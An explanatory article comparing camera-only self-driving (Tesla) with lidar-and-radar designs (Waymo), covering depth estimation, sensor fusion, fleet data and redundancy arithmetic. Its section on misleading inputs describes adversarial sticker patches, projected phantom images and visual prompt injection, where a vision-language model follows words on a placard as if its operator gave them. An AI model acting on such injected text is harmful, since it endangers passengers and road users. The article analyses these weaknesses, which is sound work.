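# Camera-only self-driving and the signs, objects and conditions that mislead it

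## How a car drives by camera and what can mislead it

Camera-only driving means controlling a car with cameras and software, without lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) or radar (a sensor that measures distance and relative speed with radio waves). Tesla, the American carmaker, is the best-known company using this approach. It dropped radar in 2021, as InsideEVs recounts in *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better*. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest operator of driverless taxis, equips its cars with cameras, lidar and radar.

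Researchers have used stickers, projected images and printed sentences to make camera systems miss real objects or report objects that were not there. Low sun, fog and unusual cargo have caused similar errors by accident. People in the field explain these failures in three ways. Some think the software has not yet had enough of the right training. Others blame the lack of distance sensors. A third group holds that recognition learned from examples is itself the weak part, whichever sensors supply its data. Judging between these explanations requires a rough understanding of how the car gets from a camera image to a decision to brake.

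### From light to steering

Each pixel in a camera's sensor records the amount and colour of light arriving from one direction, but not how far that light travelled. Tesla's cars have seven or eight 5-megapixel cameras, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work.

The traditional way to turn those pixels into driving is a chain of separate programs. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of car perception software, divides the chain into sensing, perception, planning and control, and perception into detection, tracking and prediction. Suppose one video frame shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

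The first step is detection, in which a neural network takes the frame and returns a list of objects. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that engineers set by training it on examples, rather than by writing rules. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on car perception, describes each entry in the list as a box around the object in the image, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The network produces this score, usually a number between 0 and 1, and software typically discards entries that fall below a threshold. A high score is not an independent check that the object exists, and a network can give a high score to something that is not there.

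Tracking then links detections from one frame to the next, so that a pedestrian who appears in both is treated as one person with a path and a speed. A detection that appears for only one frame may never become a track, which is one reason an error in a single frame doesn't always lead to a driving error. Prediction extends the path a few seconds ahead. Meanwhile, another program works out where the car is, often using a detailed stored map. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the remaining steps, in which the planner chooses a safe and comfortable trajectory and the controller converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

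The chain lets engineers test and replace one program at a time. It also relies on each program treating the output of the one before it as correct, which Khan and colleagues call a trust assumption. In such a design, the planner works from the list of objects, not the image. If the pedestrian's box is missing, the planner will produce a trajectory that would be sensible if the road were empty.

An end-to-end system merges the links into one network (or several joined ones) that engineers train on the whole task, so an error in the final driving output leads to corrections all the way back to the layers that process the pixels. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They write that such a network commonly learns first to imitate competent human drivers,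 then improves on rare and dangerous situations through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for safe and smooth driving.

Elluswamy gave two reasons for the switch. The hand-over from perception to planning loses information, especially about uncertainty, and some judgements are hard to write as code. His example was a car that has to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly crossing into the oncoming lane. He estimated that the system takes in about two billion tokens (small units of data) for thirty seconds of driving and outputs two, one for the next steering and one for the next acceleration.

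Systems described as "end-to-end" differ in how much of the old chain they keep. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term overloaded and notes that such systems keep a good deal of learned structure. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes designs that go straight from sensor data to control, with no intermediate task, from those that keep detection, prediction and planning as recognisable parts and train them together. Elluswamy said Tesla's network no longer perceives vehicles and road edges in an explicit step, but the same model can still output traffic signs, objects or a map of which parts of the surrounding space are filled (the job of an occupancy network). He regards these side outputs as a help in debugging and a partial guarantee of safety. They do help with debugging, but they are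 weaker as a safety guarantee because a correct side output does not prove that the steering depended on it.

### Who is driving

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). The level depends on the roles the design assigns to the human and the system, not on how well they perform them. At Levels 1 and 2, the human is the driver and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask the human to take over. At Level 4, the system drives within a limited area or set of conditions and needs no human to take over. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from these levels because it acts only for a moment, but it can still stop a car unnecessarily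 if it is misled.

When a car can be deceived, the important distinction is between driver assistance, which a human supervises, and driverless operation, where no one in the car is ready to correct a mistake. Tesla offers both. Its customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which remains at Level 2, as the technology site TechSpot noted in August 2026. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, makes the driver responsible at all times. By the autumn of 2026, Tesla's taxi service covered parts of six American metropolitan areas and had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays a report by the trade site Electrek. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the same service still needs a safety driver. The public can ride in a Tesla with no steering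 wheel or pedals in Austin and, since November 2026, in Dallas, as Teslarati reports in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Waymo's service operates at Level 4 and is much larger. It provides more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen American cities, according to *Tesla* in the Austrian magazine Trend.

When a sticker or a patch of glare misleads a supervised car, an attentive driver may brake or steer in time to prevent a crash, so the failure doesn't appear in crash counts. In a driverless car, the software has to recover without a driver, perhaps with help from staff who watch remotely.

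### Why one image does not fix distance

Anything along a pixel's line of sight could have sent the light that the pixel records. The consequence for size is a simple formula:

image height = f × H / Z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and Z is its distance. If f is 1,000 pixels, an object 1.5 m tall, about the height of a car, spans 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels at 50 m. A picture of that object, 0.75 m tall and 25 m away, also spans 1,000 × 0.75 / 25 = 30 pixels. A good enough picture will match the real object in colour and outline too.

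*MonoMIP* (2026), which proposes a method for locating objects with one camera, calls estimating distance from a single image an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer. *OBMO* (2022) says this ambiguity also makes training unstable, because objects at different depths can have the same bounding box and look much the same, so the network is trained to give different depths for nearly identical inputs.

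Networks still estimate distance from single images, often well, because ordinary roads are full of regularities. Most cars are about the same height, so one that looks small is probably far away, but a half-size picture of a car makes this inference wrong. The point where an object touches the road also helps. On flat ground, a camera at height Y sees that point f × Y / Z pixels below the horizon. If the camera is 1.4 m up, the real object at 50 m meets the road 28 pixels below the horizon, and a picture standing on the road at 25 m meets it 56 pixels below. One frame can therefore be enough to reveal the picture, provided that the software relies on ground contact, the road is flat and the picture reaches the ground, which one on a hoarding or the back of a lorry does not.

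Finding out which regularity a network has learned takes testing, and the answer can be surprising. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested MonoDepth, a research network trained on German road scenes. They cut cars out of photographs and pasted them into others at up to three times their original distance, changing the size, the vertical position or both. The network's estimates stayed close to the true distance when both changed together, but ran slightly high and scattered more when only the position changed. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

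Relying on position can produce wrong distances when the car pitches, because pitching shifts the horizon in the image. With f = 1,000, one degree of pitch moves the whole image by about 17 pixels, and a nose-up tilt of that size would make an object 50 m away appear roughly 31 m away if the software made no correction. MonoDepth corrected for part of the shift. In van Dijk and de Croon's two tests, its estimate of the horizon followed 60 and 71 percent of the true shift. MonoDepth is old and small by present standards, and Tesla has published nothing comparable about its own network. The method of testing still applies to other networks, because good average accuracy does not reveal which cue a network uses, and an object can mislead the network by disrupting that cue alone.

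The software can resolve the ambiguity by comparing images as the car moves. After the car advances 5 m, the real object is 45 m away and spans 33.3 pixels, an increase of 11 percent, while the picture is 20 m away and spans 37.5 pixels, an increase of 25 percent. From the growth and the distance travelled, the software can work out both distances without knowing how tall anything is. It needs several frames to do this, because at 72 km/h and 30 frames a second the car moves 0.67 m between frames, and after one such step the two image heights differ by less than half a pixel.

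The calculation also assumes that the object stands still. A real car 50 m away that drives towards the camera at the camera's own speed will be 40 m away after the same interval, and it will then span 37.5 pixels, just like the stationary picture. Both grow by the same amount in the image, so the software has to tell them apart by using where the object touches the ground, the surrounding scene or a second camera. Between the images from two side-by-side cameras, a near object shifts more than a far one. With the cameras 0.3 m apart, the shift is 6 pixels at 50 m and 12 pixels at 25 m. Camera-only cars therefore have the information to detect many flat pictures, but the geometry does not show whether the trained software uses it.

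### What lidar and radar measure

Lidar measures distance without any of these inferences. It sends out a pulse of infrared laser light and times the echo. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives the range as the speed of light multiplied by the echo time and divided by two, because the light covers the distance twice. The echo returns after about 333 nanoseconds from the object at 50 m and about 167 from the picture at 25 m, so a single pulse is enough to distinguish them. The sensor sweeps its beams across the scene to build a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, in which a flat board appears flat.

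Lidar has physical limits too. The power of the returning light falls with the square of the distance, and eye-safety rules limit how much engineers can increase the laser's power to compensate. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter and absorb the light. Li and Ibanez-Guzman also rate lidar as unsatisfactory for identifying objects, which is why carmakers that use it pair it with cameras.

Automotive radar transmits a radio wave of steadily changing frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a different frequency, and the difference between the two gives the distance. A moving target also shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), which gives its speed towards or away from the car. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the range of modern units as up to 250 m. Radar measures motion directly, an advantage that *RaMOD* (2026) builds on,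 whereas cameras and most lidars have to infer it by comparing successive readings. A less common type of lidar, with a continuous beam, also measures speed. Radar works well in rain and fog, but its resolution is low and the strength of the echo depends on the material. Metal returns a strong echo, while wood is almost transparent to radar, as *AD²* (2026) notes.

Neither sensor registers colour. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the colour resolution of both as "none". A red traffic light and a green one have the same shape at the same distance, so Autoware and Apollo, two widely used open-source driving platforms, both take the state of the lights from camera images, according to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025). The sensors can't detect printed text by its shape either, because ink has no depth that they could measure. Lidar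 does record how strongly each point reflects, so bold lettering may leave a faint trace, but not one reliable enough for reading signs. Apart from whatever a stored map contains, a car with lidar depends on its cameras for the meaning of signs and signals just as a Tesla does.

A car with several kinds of sensor must combine their data, and the stage at which it does so matters. In early fusion, the software merges the raw data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image, and a single network then interprets the result. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and another program reconciles their conclusions. It may, for example, treat a lidar box and a camera box as the same object if they overlap by more than a set fraction. What Wei and colleagues call feature-level fusion merges partly processed data, and they describe it as the most widely used approach today.

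Late fusion keeps each sensor's detections separate, so a disagreement is visible. If the camera's detector finds a car at 50 m and the lidar's finds a flat surface at 25 m, the car's response depends on a rule that an engineer wrote or a network learned. Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can target this rule too.

### Four kinds of misleading input

Things that mislead a car's perception fall into four kinds, according to what goes wrong.

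Some misleading inputs are made deliberately. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong output, and an adversarial patch is a printed version confined to one area of the scene. A familiar example is a sticker on a stop sign. A human driver still recognizes the sign, but a network vulnerable to the pattern may classify it as a different sign or fail to detect it. The pattern need not depict anything, and its designer finds it by searching for whatever makes the model fail.

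A driving system can also mistake a picture for a real object, or written words for a real order, even when its network recognises the content correctly. For example, an advertising poster may show a stop sign that no driver should obey, and no attacker is needed to put it there. The half-size picture at 25 m is another example. Researchers call a projected or displayed image a phantom when a perception system takes it for the real object. Written words become a risk with vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, and which some developers now use in driving. If such a model follows a sentence on a placard as though its operator had given the instruction, the placard is a visual prompt injection.

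Unfamiliar objects, which researchers call "out-of-distribution", are unlike anything in the model's training data. One example is a loading ramp that sticks out of a parked lorry. Tesla lists ramps, cargo and open doors protruding from vehicles, as well as debris in the road, among the situations in which its drivers may have to intervene. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, MonoDepth did not reliably detect either of them, and where it failed, the depth map showed flat road. This category can overlap with others. A trailer with a life-size landscape painted on its side is both a picture and an unfamiliar object, and it may take experiments to find out which caused a given mistake.

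Lastly, some conditions spoil the image before the software interprets it. A common example is a low sun straight ahead. Tesla warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade its system, and Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds oncoming headlights and dirty cameras. Severe glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, which erases the detail that would have distinguished a pedestrian from the road behind. Earlier frames or another camera may supply the missing detail. Otherwise, the software can at most detect the loss of visibility and slow the car down.

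## The case that cameras are enough

Tesla warns its owners about glare, fog and protruding loads, but its engineers hold that the camera images already contain the information a driver needs. They attribute errors to software that does not yet extract all of it. Elluswamy made this argument in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a conference talk from early that year. When a listener asked why he was so sure that cameras were enough, he asked how the listener had got there that day. He said that people treat self-driving as a sensor problem when it is an AI problem. Developers turned to lidar around 2008, he said, because software was then too weak to extract the same information from images.

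If he is right, better training should remove most of the errors that pictures, strange objects and poor light now cause.

### The example of human drivers

Engineers designed roads, signs and signals for people who look at them. In a 2021 post quoted by the investment researchers at Contrary Research, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and silicon neural networks are the "only way" to a general solution to self-driving. Elluswamy takes a milder position, saying that Tesla wants to drive with the infrastructure and tools people already have, and that aids such as extra mirrors at junctions can come later, provided the basic system does not depend on them.

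Human drivers prove that the light reaching a windscreen carries enough information for a human brain to drive at a human standard, but this doesn't support Musk's "only way" claim. It also leaves open whether a network small enough to run in a car can extract the same information, and whether the human standard is the right one for a machine that could also carry lidar.

Eyes also differ from car cameras. An eye adapts as the gaze moves from a bright sky to a dark underpass, while a fixed camera must record both at once. If the contrast exceeds the camera's dynamic range (the darkest to the brightest detail it can register), either the sky or the underpass loses detail. A driver facing a low sun can lower the visor, squint, or lean over to see past a dirty patch of glass.

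Some of these points have good answers. Tesla's cameras look in all directions at once, which no driver can do, and the car's motion supplies much of the change of viewpoint that a driver gets by moving the head. In a June 2026 talk, also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy added that a computer is never distracted. The answer on dynamic range and visibility is weaker. He showed a clip of a Tesla driving through dense fog and said it was no problem, but we can't tell from one successful drive how often such drives fail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

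The human brain may be harder to match than the eye. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) points out that human vision does much more than detect objects and judge their distance, and that neural networks struggle to work out causes in situations unlike their training data. A driver who passes a lorry loaded with traffic lights knows at once that the lights aren't directing traffic. Elluswamy could accept all of this, because lidar would not supply the missing understanding either. But lidar could still help when the software misunderstands a scene, because it measures the distance to a wall however the software interprets the paint on it.

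Tesla's side also argues that every car has to read traffic lights, signs and gestures by camera, so any company that fits lidar must build a very capable vision system as well. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, told a computer vision conference in 2021 that driving by vision alone is technically harder, but that once it works, the car can in principle go anywhere on earth without additional sensors.

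The first half of that argument is sound, and Waymo's reliance on cameras for signals supports it. The second half doesn't follow from the first. Recognising a red light requires identifying colour and shape, while stopping short of a wall requires estimating distance, and a network can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. Karpathy also objected to lidar because its users must build and update a detailed map of every road, which he called unscalable. That is an argument against depending on stored maps, but a car can use lidar to detect obstacles on unmapped roads.

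### The removal of radar

Until 2021 Tesla's cars combined cameras with a forward radar. That spring the company began building cars without the radar, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y for North America. It limited some driver-assistance features during the change, and later switched off the radar in older cars. In 2022 it dropped the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, according to Electrek (2026).

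In April 2021, Musk argued that when radar and vision disagree, one should believe vision because it is much more precise. He later wrote that radar had come to reduce the system's signal-to-noise ratio. Karpathy said Tesla's network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise".

Textbook statistics suggest that this shouldn't happen. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors whose typical sizes are a and b, and neither sensor reads consistently high or low. If the software weights each reading correctly, the typical error of the combined estimate is

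1 / √(1/a² + 1/b²)

Combining sensors with errors of 2 m and 4 m gives an error of about 1.8 m, so even the worse sensor helps. If Karpathy's "hundred times better" meant an error one hundredth the size, adding the radar would still reduce the error, but only by about 0.005 percent, which is too little to be useful.

The problem with radar was that the formula assumes both sensors are measuring the same object. Karpathy's examples included slowdowns under bridges. A radar that resolves height poorly can measure the distance to a steel bridge correctly without showing that the car will pass beneath it. Averaging that distance with the camera's estimate for the open road makes no sense, so the software has to decide whether the echo belongs to something in the car's path. If it treats the echo as an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily. If it filters out such echoes, it may also miss a lorry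 parked under the bridge. In another example, the radar repeatedly lost and regained a car ahead that was braking hard. In a third, the old combined system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 m, while the new vision network began slowing the car at 180 m.

Tesla chose to show these cases, and it did not publish a comparison of crash rates with and without radar. They are a reasonable argument against the radar Tesla was using, but a weaker one against lidar, which would have measured the height of the bridge. Removing a sensor also removes its disagreements with the cameras without showing which was right, and when a picture has misled the cameras, such a disagreement may be the only sign of the error.

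Cost and engineering effort also factored into the decision. After leaving Tesla, Karpathy said that additional sensors complicate the software, data pipelines, supply chain and manufacturing, according to Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. He connected this with Musk's maxim that "the best part is no part".

### What a large fleet records

Cheap hardware also helps Tesla's argument because it lets the company collect data from every car it sells. A Tesla has eight cameras, while Waymo's fifth-generation car had 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, by Contrary Research's count. A company can afford to put eight cameras on every car, and each car can then send back recordings of unusual events. Karpathy considers such a fleet more important than lidar and expects other companies to drop lidar in time, according to Torque News. Philip Koopman,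 a safety engineer outside Tesla, writes in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* that Tesla has a huge fleet but cannot afford expensive sensors on it, while its rivals have better sensors on far fewer cars.

Elluswamy says the fleet can produce 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. A situation that arises once in a million hours would occur about four times a day. A thousand cars that each drove ten hours a day would encounter it about once every hundred days. Most of the recordings are dull, and Tesla could not store them all, so it has to choose which to keep. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* lists some of the methods: hand-written triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and comparisons of what the model predicted with what then happened.

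In an early version that Karpathy described, his team wrote more than 200 triggers over four months and ran new networks in "shadow mode", where they made predictions inside customers' cars without controlling the cars. The engineers compared the output with the older system, the radar and the driver's behaviour, corrected the errors, added data and trained again. They repeated this process seven times. The resulting dataset contained a million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects.

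Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to new places. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that the first version Tesla shipped in China had no Chinese training data, and he showed videos of it handling narrow mountain roads there. The videos were selected, but driving in an unfamiliar country is a harder test than repeating a known route.

The method has a weakness with misleading images. A trigger fires when something contradicts the network or when an engineer has anticipated the situation. Karpathy doubted that anyone could automate the second kind of trigger. If a network confidently mistakes a picture for open road, the recording may look routine until the driver brakes. One of the 2021 triggers was disagreement between camera and radar, which cars without radar cannot produce. Rare accidents recur across a large fleet, but an attacker can make a pattern that no Tesla has filmed.

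Waymo disputes the premise about cost. Electrek reports that its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said each generation of the company's hardware, now in its sixth, drastically cut the price. He also said today's lidar price has "a fairly short shelf life". Cheap lidar would remove much of the trade-off that Koopman describes.

### Depth from video and objects without names

The network also needs to judge distance for any of this to be useful. Karpathy's team trained it to do so using labelled examples. The team made the labels after the drive, when software had more time to process each clip and could use later frames to work out where a car had been earlier. Tesla also checked these labels against radar readings, so the network that replaced radar had partly learned from it.

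By 2023 Tesla was combining clips from several cars that had passed through the same place. In his *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023), Elluswamy showed how the company aligned those trips and reconstructed the scene in three dimensions. The reconstruction finds distance by comparing many viewpoints, which is slow but geometrically sound. The network in the car then learns to produce similar results immediately from the car's own eight views.

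That leaves the network relying on learned cues. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger said that Tesla's front cameras are probably too close together to triangulate. Leaf Jiang, whose company Nodar sells camera systems that do triangulate, said that inferred distance is less reliable in ambiguous cases, such as telling an adult at 50 m from a child at 25 m. Jiang has a commercial interest, but his example has the same geometry as the half-size picture of a car.

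Objects the network cannot identify posed another problem. Elluswamy explained Tesla's solution, the occupancy network, in his *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022). Tesla had first labelled each pixel as drivable or not, then tried predicting a depth for each pixel. Both methods worked poorly at a distance when their output was converted into three dimensions. A few pixels near the horizon covered a large area of road, straight walls came out wavy, and the edges of vehicles smeared into the background.

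An occupancy network starts from the space around the car instead of the image. It works in these steps:

1. Software corrects the images from all eight cameras for lens distortion and small differences in mounting.
2. An image network turns each picture into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the shapes and textures in each region.
3. For each position in a three-dimensional grid around the car, the network looks up the features that bear on that position in all the images. It learns in training which ones to weigh most heavily, a technique called attention.
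4. It combines them into a coarse description of the space and then refines this into smaller cells, known as voxels.
5. For each voxel, it outputs the probability that something fills it.
6. It lines up the descriptions from several recent moments, allowing for the car's own movement, and estimates how the contents of each voxel are moving. Tesla calls this occupancy flow.

In 2022 the whole computation took less than 10 milliseconds on the car's computer. Tesla did not give a voxel size in the talk, but *Scene as Occupancy* (2023), an independent study, used voxels 0.25 to 0.5 m across.

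The last step lets the car follow moving traffic. If the software detected only that a lorry filled the space 30 m ahead, it would have to brake as though for a wall. With the flow, it can predict that the space will be empty when the car gets there.

Elluswamy's best example was a pickup truck that looked like a fence. Tesla then had separate networks for moving and fixed objects. The first recognised the truck on the highway, but after the truck had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network no longer classified it as a moving object, and there was a risk that neither network would detect it. The occupancy network covers both kinds of object, so it marks the truck's voxels as occupied however the software classifies the truck. It also marks the space taken up by a load that sticks out beyond the box a detector would draw around a vehicle.

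This is a real advance on a detector that can report only the classes in its list. It should also help with some pictures. If a billboard shows a life-size photograph of a car, the correct output is a thin filled sheet where the billboard stands. If a figure is projected onto the road, the correct output is empty space above the road surface.

But the network infers every one of those probabilities from pixels, with no radar or lidar echo to check them against. If the features of a painted wall resemble those of open road, it may mark the voxels there as empty. Elluswamy acknowledged in 2022 that glare, dirt and raindrops spoil the reconstructions that Tesla uses in training, and suggested features less sensitive to lighting as one remedy. A year later he said that the software also has to know what the filled voxels are made of, because smoke and flying paper fill space but a car can drive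 through them. Since Tesla moved to end-to-end driving, occupancy has been only a side output.

Tesla's backup hardware doesn't close this gap. Each car has two main processors with separate power supplies, and Elluswamy says they run copies of the networks and cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but a misleading scene reaches both copies and may well fool both.

### Tesla's driverless cars in late 2026

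On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, its two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. The agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000. The query concerns what process and data Tesla relied on to certify that the car meets federal safety standards, and how far Tesla did so by deciding that some of those standards don't apply. An audit query is not a finding of fault, and this one does not cover whether cameras are enough.

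Tesla's driverless fleet in Texas has grown quickly since the launch, when the state had authorised 314 cars, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that by mid-November the state register listed 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, compared with 1,321 Waymo cars, though registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla still has far less driverless experience than Waymo. In September it claimed one million unsupervised miles, while Waymo had passed 200 million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

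Tesla's total had reached nearly 2 million miles by the autumn, which is too few to support firm conclusions. The company says the average American driver has one major collision every 660,164 miles, or about three in 2 million miles. If collisions happen at random, a fleet only as safe as that driver would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of having no major collisions over that distance. Even a perfect record would show little about deliberate attacks, because few of the cars are likely to have encountered one.

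The supervised fleet has driven much further. Tesla reports 6,006,200 miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving engaged and 2,031,221 for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that nobody has independently audited these figures. The Full Self-Driving figure measures the software and an attentive human together, so it cannot show how the cameras would do alone.

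Tesla began sending version 15 of the software to its first customers on 21 November 2026, with wide release due in December. On an earnings call described in techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elluswamy said the same software drives the taxis. Tesla credits a new image-processing network, trained on millions of internet videos, with cutting the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. Its engineers' view predicts this kind of gain, but outsiders cannot check the figure because Tesla has not said what it counts as a critical intervention. Customers must still watch the road. In April Musk said they would "probably" get unsupervised driving in the last quarter of 2026. By October Elluswamy expected the first customer cars to join the driverless fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

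## The case for adding sensors that measure distance

Most people who want lidar and radar on driverless cars accept that a car can drive on cameras alone. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said in a talk in the summer of 2026 that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car that only has to match a human. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that he objects to using only cameras on driverless cars that should be far safer than people, because with "weak sensing" safety gains level off too early.

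Dolgov described reliability as a ladder of nines (90 percent, 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on), where each step takes about ten times the effort of the one before. A system can improve quickly at first, look excellent in a demonstration and then stall before it is reliable enough for its purpose. Tesla's rapid progress between versions is therefore weak evidence that it will become reliable enough. But this alone is no reason to expect cameras to stall sooner than other sensors.

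### Distance that does not depend on appearance

A camera system infers distance from how the scene looks, so anything that distorts the scene's appearance can also distort the distance estimate. If the network mistakes a painted wall for open road, its distance estimate is likely to contain the same mistake and can't serve as a check. Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light that reflects off the wall, and that time is the same whatever is painted there, although a very dark surface may return too little light to detect.

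The case for distance sensors is strongest for unfamiliar objects. A loading ramp reflects laser light whether or not any network has learned to recognise ramps. The reflection isn't always enough to decide whether to brake, though, because an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size have much the same shape.

Lidar and radar also help in many cases where the camera image is spoiled, because they supply their own illumination. Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another clip, children chased dogs across an unlit street. Waymo chose these examples, so we can't infer from them how often such scenes occur. They do show that a camera can fail to record information a driver needs, which better training can't recover. Thick fog weakens lidar as well, so the car has to rely on radar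 to detect obstacles. Neither sensor can identify the colour of a traffic light when glare hides it from the camera.

Whether distance sensors help with misleading pictures and words depends on the mistake. Lidar detects flat road where a pedestrian is projected and a solid surface where a landscape is painted. But it can't distinguish a poster of a stop sign from a real one by shape, because both are flat. Measuring the distance to a placard also doesn't stop a vision-language model from following the words on it.

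Distance sensors can correct errors about whether something is there and how far away it is, but they rarely correct errors about what it means. Adversarial patterns can also cause both kinds of error. If a pattern makes the camera's detector overlook a parked car, the car still reflects laser light and radio waves. But when a sticker makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, lidar can confirm only that there is a sign.

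### What Waymo uses and what its record shows

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones that pick up sirens, according to Waymo (2024). That is 42 percent fewer cameras, lidars and radars than in the previous system. Waymo (2026) calls this combination "indispensable" and compares the lidar's output to a wireframe, to which the cameras add meaning.

In its announcement of driverless operation of the new system, Waymo (2026) describes in more detail what each type of sensor does. Short-range lidars add accurate distances to the camera images, which matters when a car door opens or a cyclist passes close by. Radar tracks the distance and speed of objects in rain and snow. The cameras have 17 megapixels, compared with five on Tesla's, and enough dynamic range to record detail in deep shadow even with headlights shining into the lens. Part of Waymo's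 advantage over a Tesla therefore comes from better cameras.

Electrek cites Waymo's report that its cars had 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles. This is strong evidence for the whole service, but Waymo also uses detailed maps and restricts where its cars operate, which makes the record harder to use as evidence for lidar. To isolate lidar's contribution, Waymo would have to compare otherwise identical systems with and without it.

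Waymo found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that better AI cannot fully compensate for inadequate sensing. The finding supports him, although it doesn't measure how many crashes the extra visibility prevents. When Fortune (2025) asked him whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, he did not answer directly and pointed to the lack of comparable safety measures.

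### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose a car's cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and a second sensor misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same hazard is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, uses the same multiplication to explain why it separates its cameras from its lidar and radar. In SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to owning two smartphones, which are unlikely to fail at the same moment. That is true of software crashes, but a single accident, such as their owner falling into a river, could disable both phones.

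Engineers call the river a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats two safeguards expected to fail separately. Suppose a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the second sensor, such as fog thick enough to stop both a camera and a lidar. Those shared misses come to 1 hazard in 100,000. For the other nine tenths, the two sensors' miss rates still multiply, which adds only about 1 in 11 million. The pair therefore misses about 1 hazard in 100,000, ten times better than the cameras alone but a hundred times worse than if the sensors failed independently. Perfecting the second sensor in all other conditions would barely change this result.

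These rates are averages over ordinary driving. At a painted wall that misleads the cameras every time, the cameras' miss rate is 1, so the pair misses the wall as often as the second sensor does alone. An attack that defeats both sensors also removes the second sensor's protection.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Shashua, includes this dependence in a formula. Let c be a limit on how many times more often two subsystems fail together than independence would predict. In the example above, c is about 100. Now suppose a car follows the majority of three subsystems, each of which misses a danger with probability at most p and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. The majority can make a mistake only if at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the chance of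 an error is at most

6 × c × p²

The paper's target is one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. If c is 1, each subsystem can make each kind of mistake up to about once in 77,000 hours. If c is 100, the limit becomes about once in 775,000 hours. The paper argues that c should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, and irrelevant metal objects affect radar more. In fog, a camera may miss an object while a lidar detects a false one because of particles in the air. The argument is plausible for weather, but a carmaker still has to measure c on the road.

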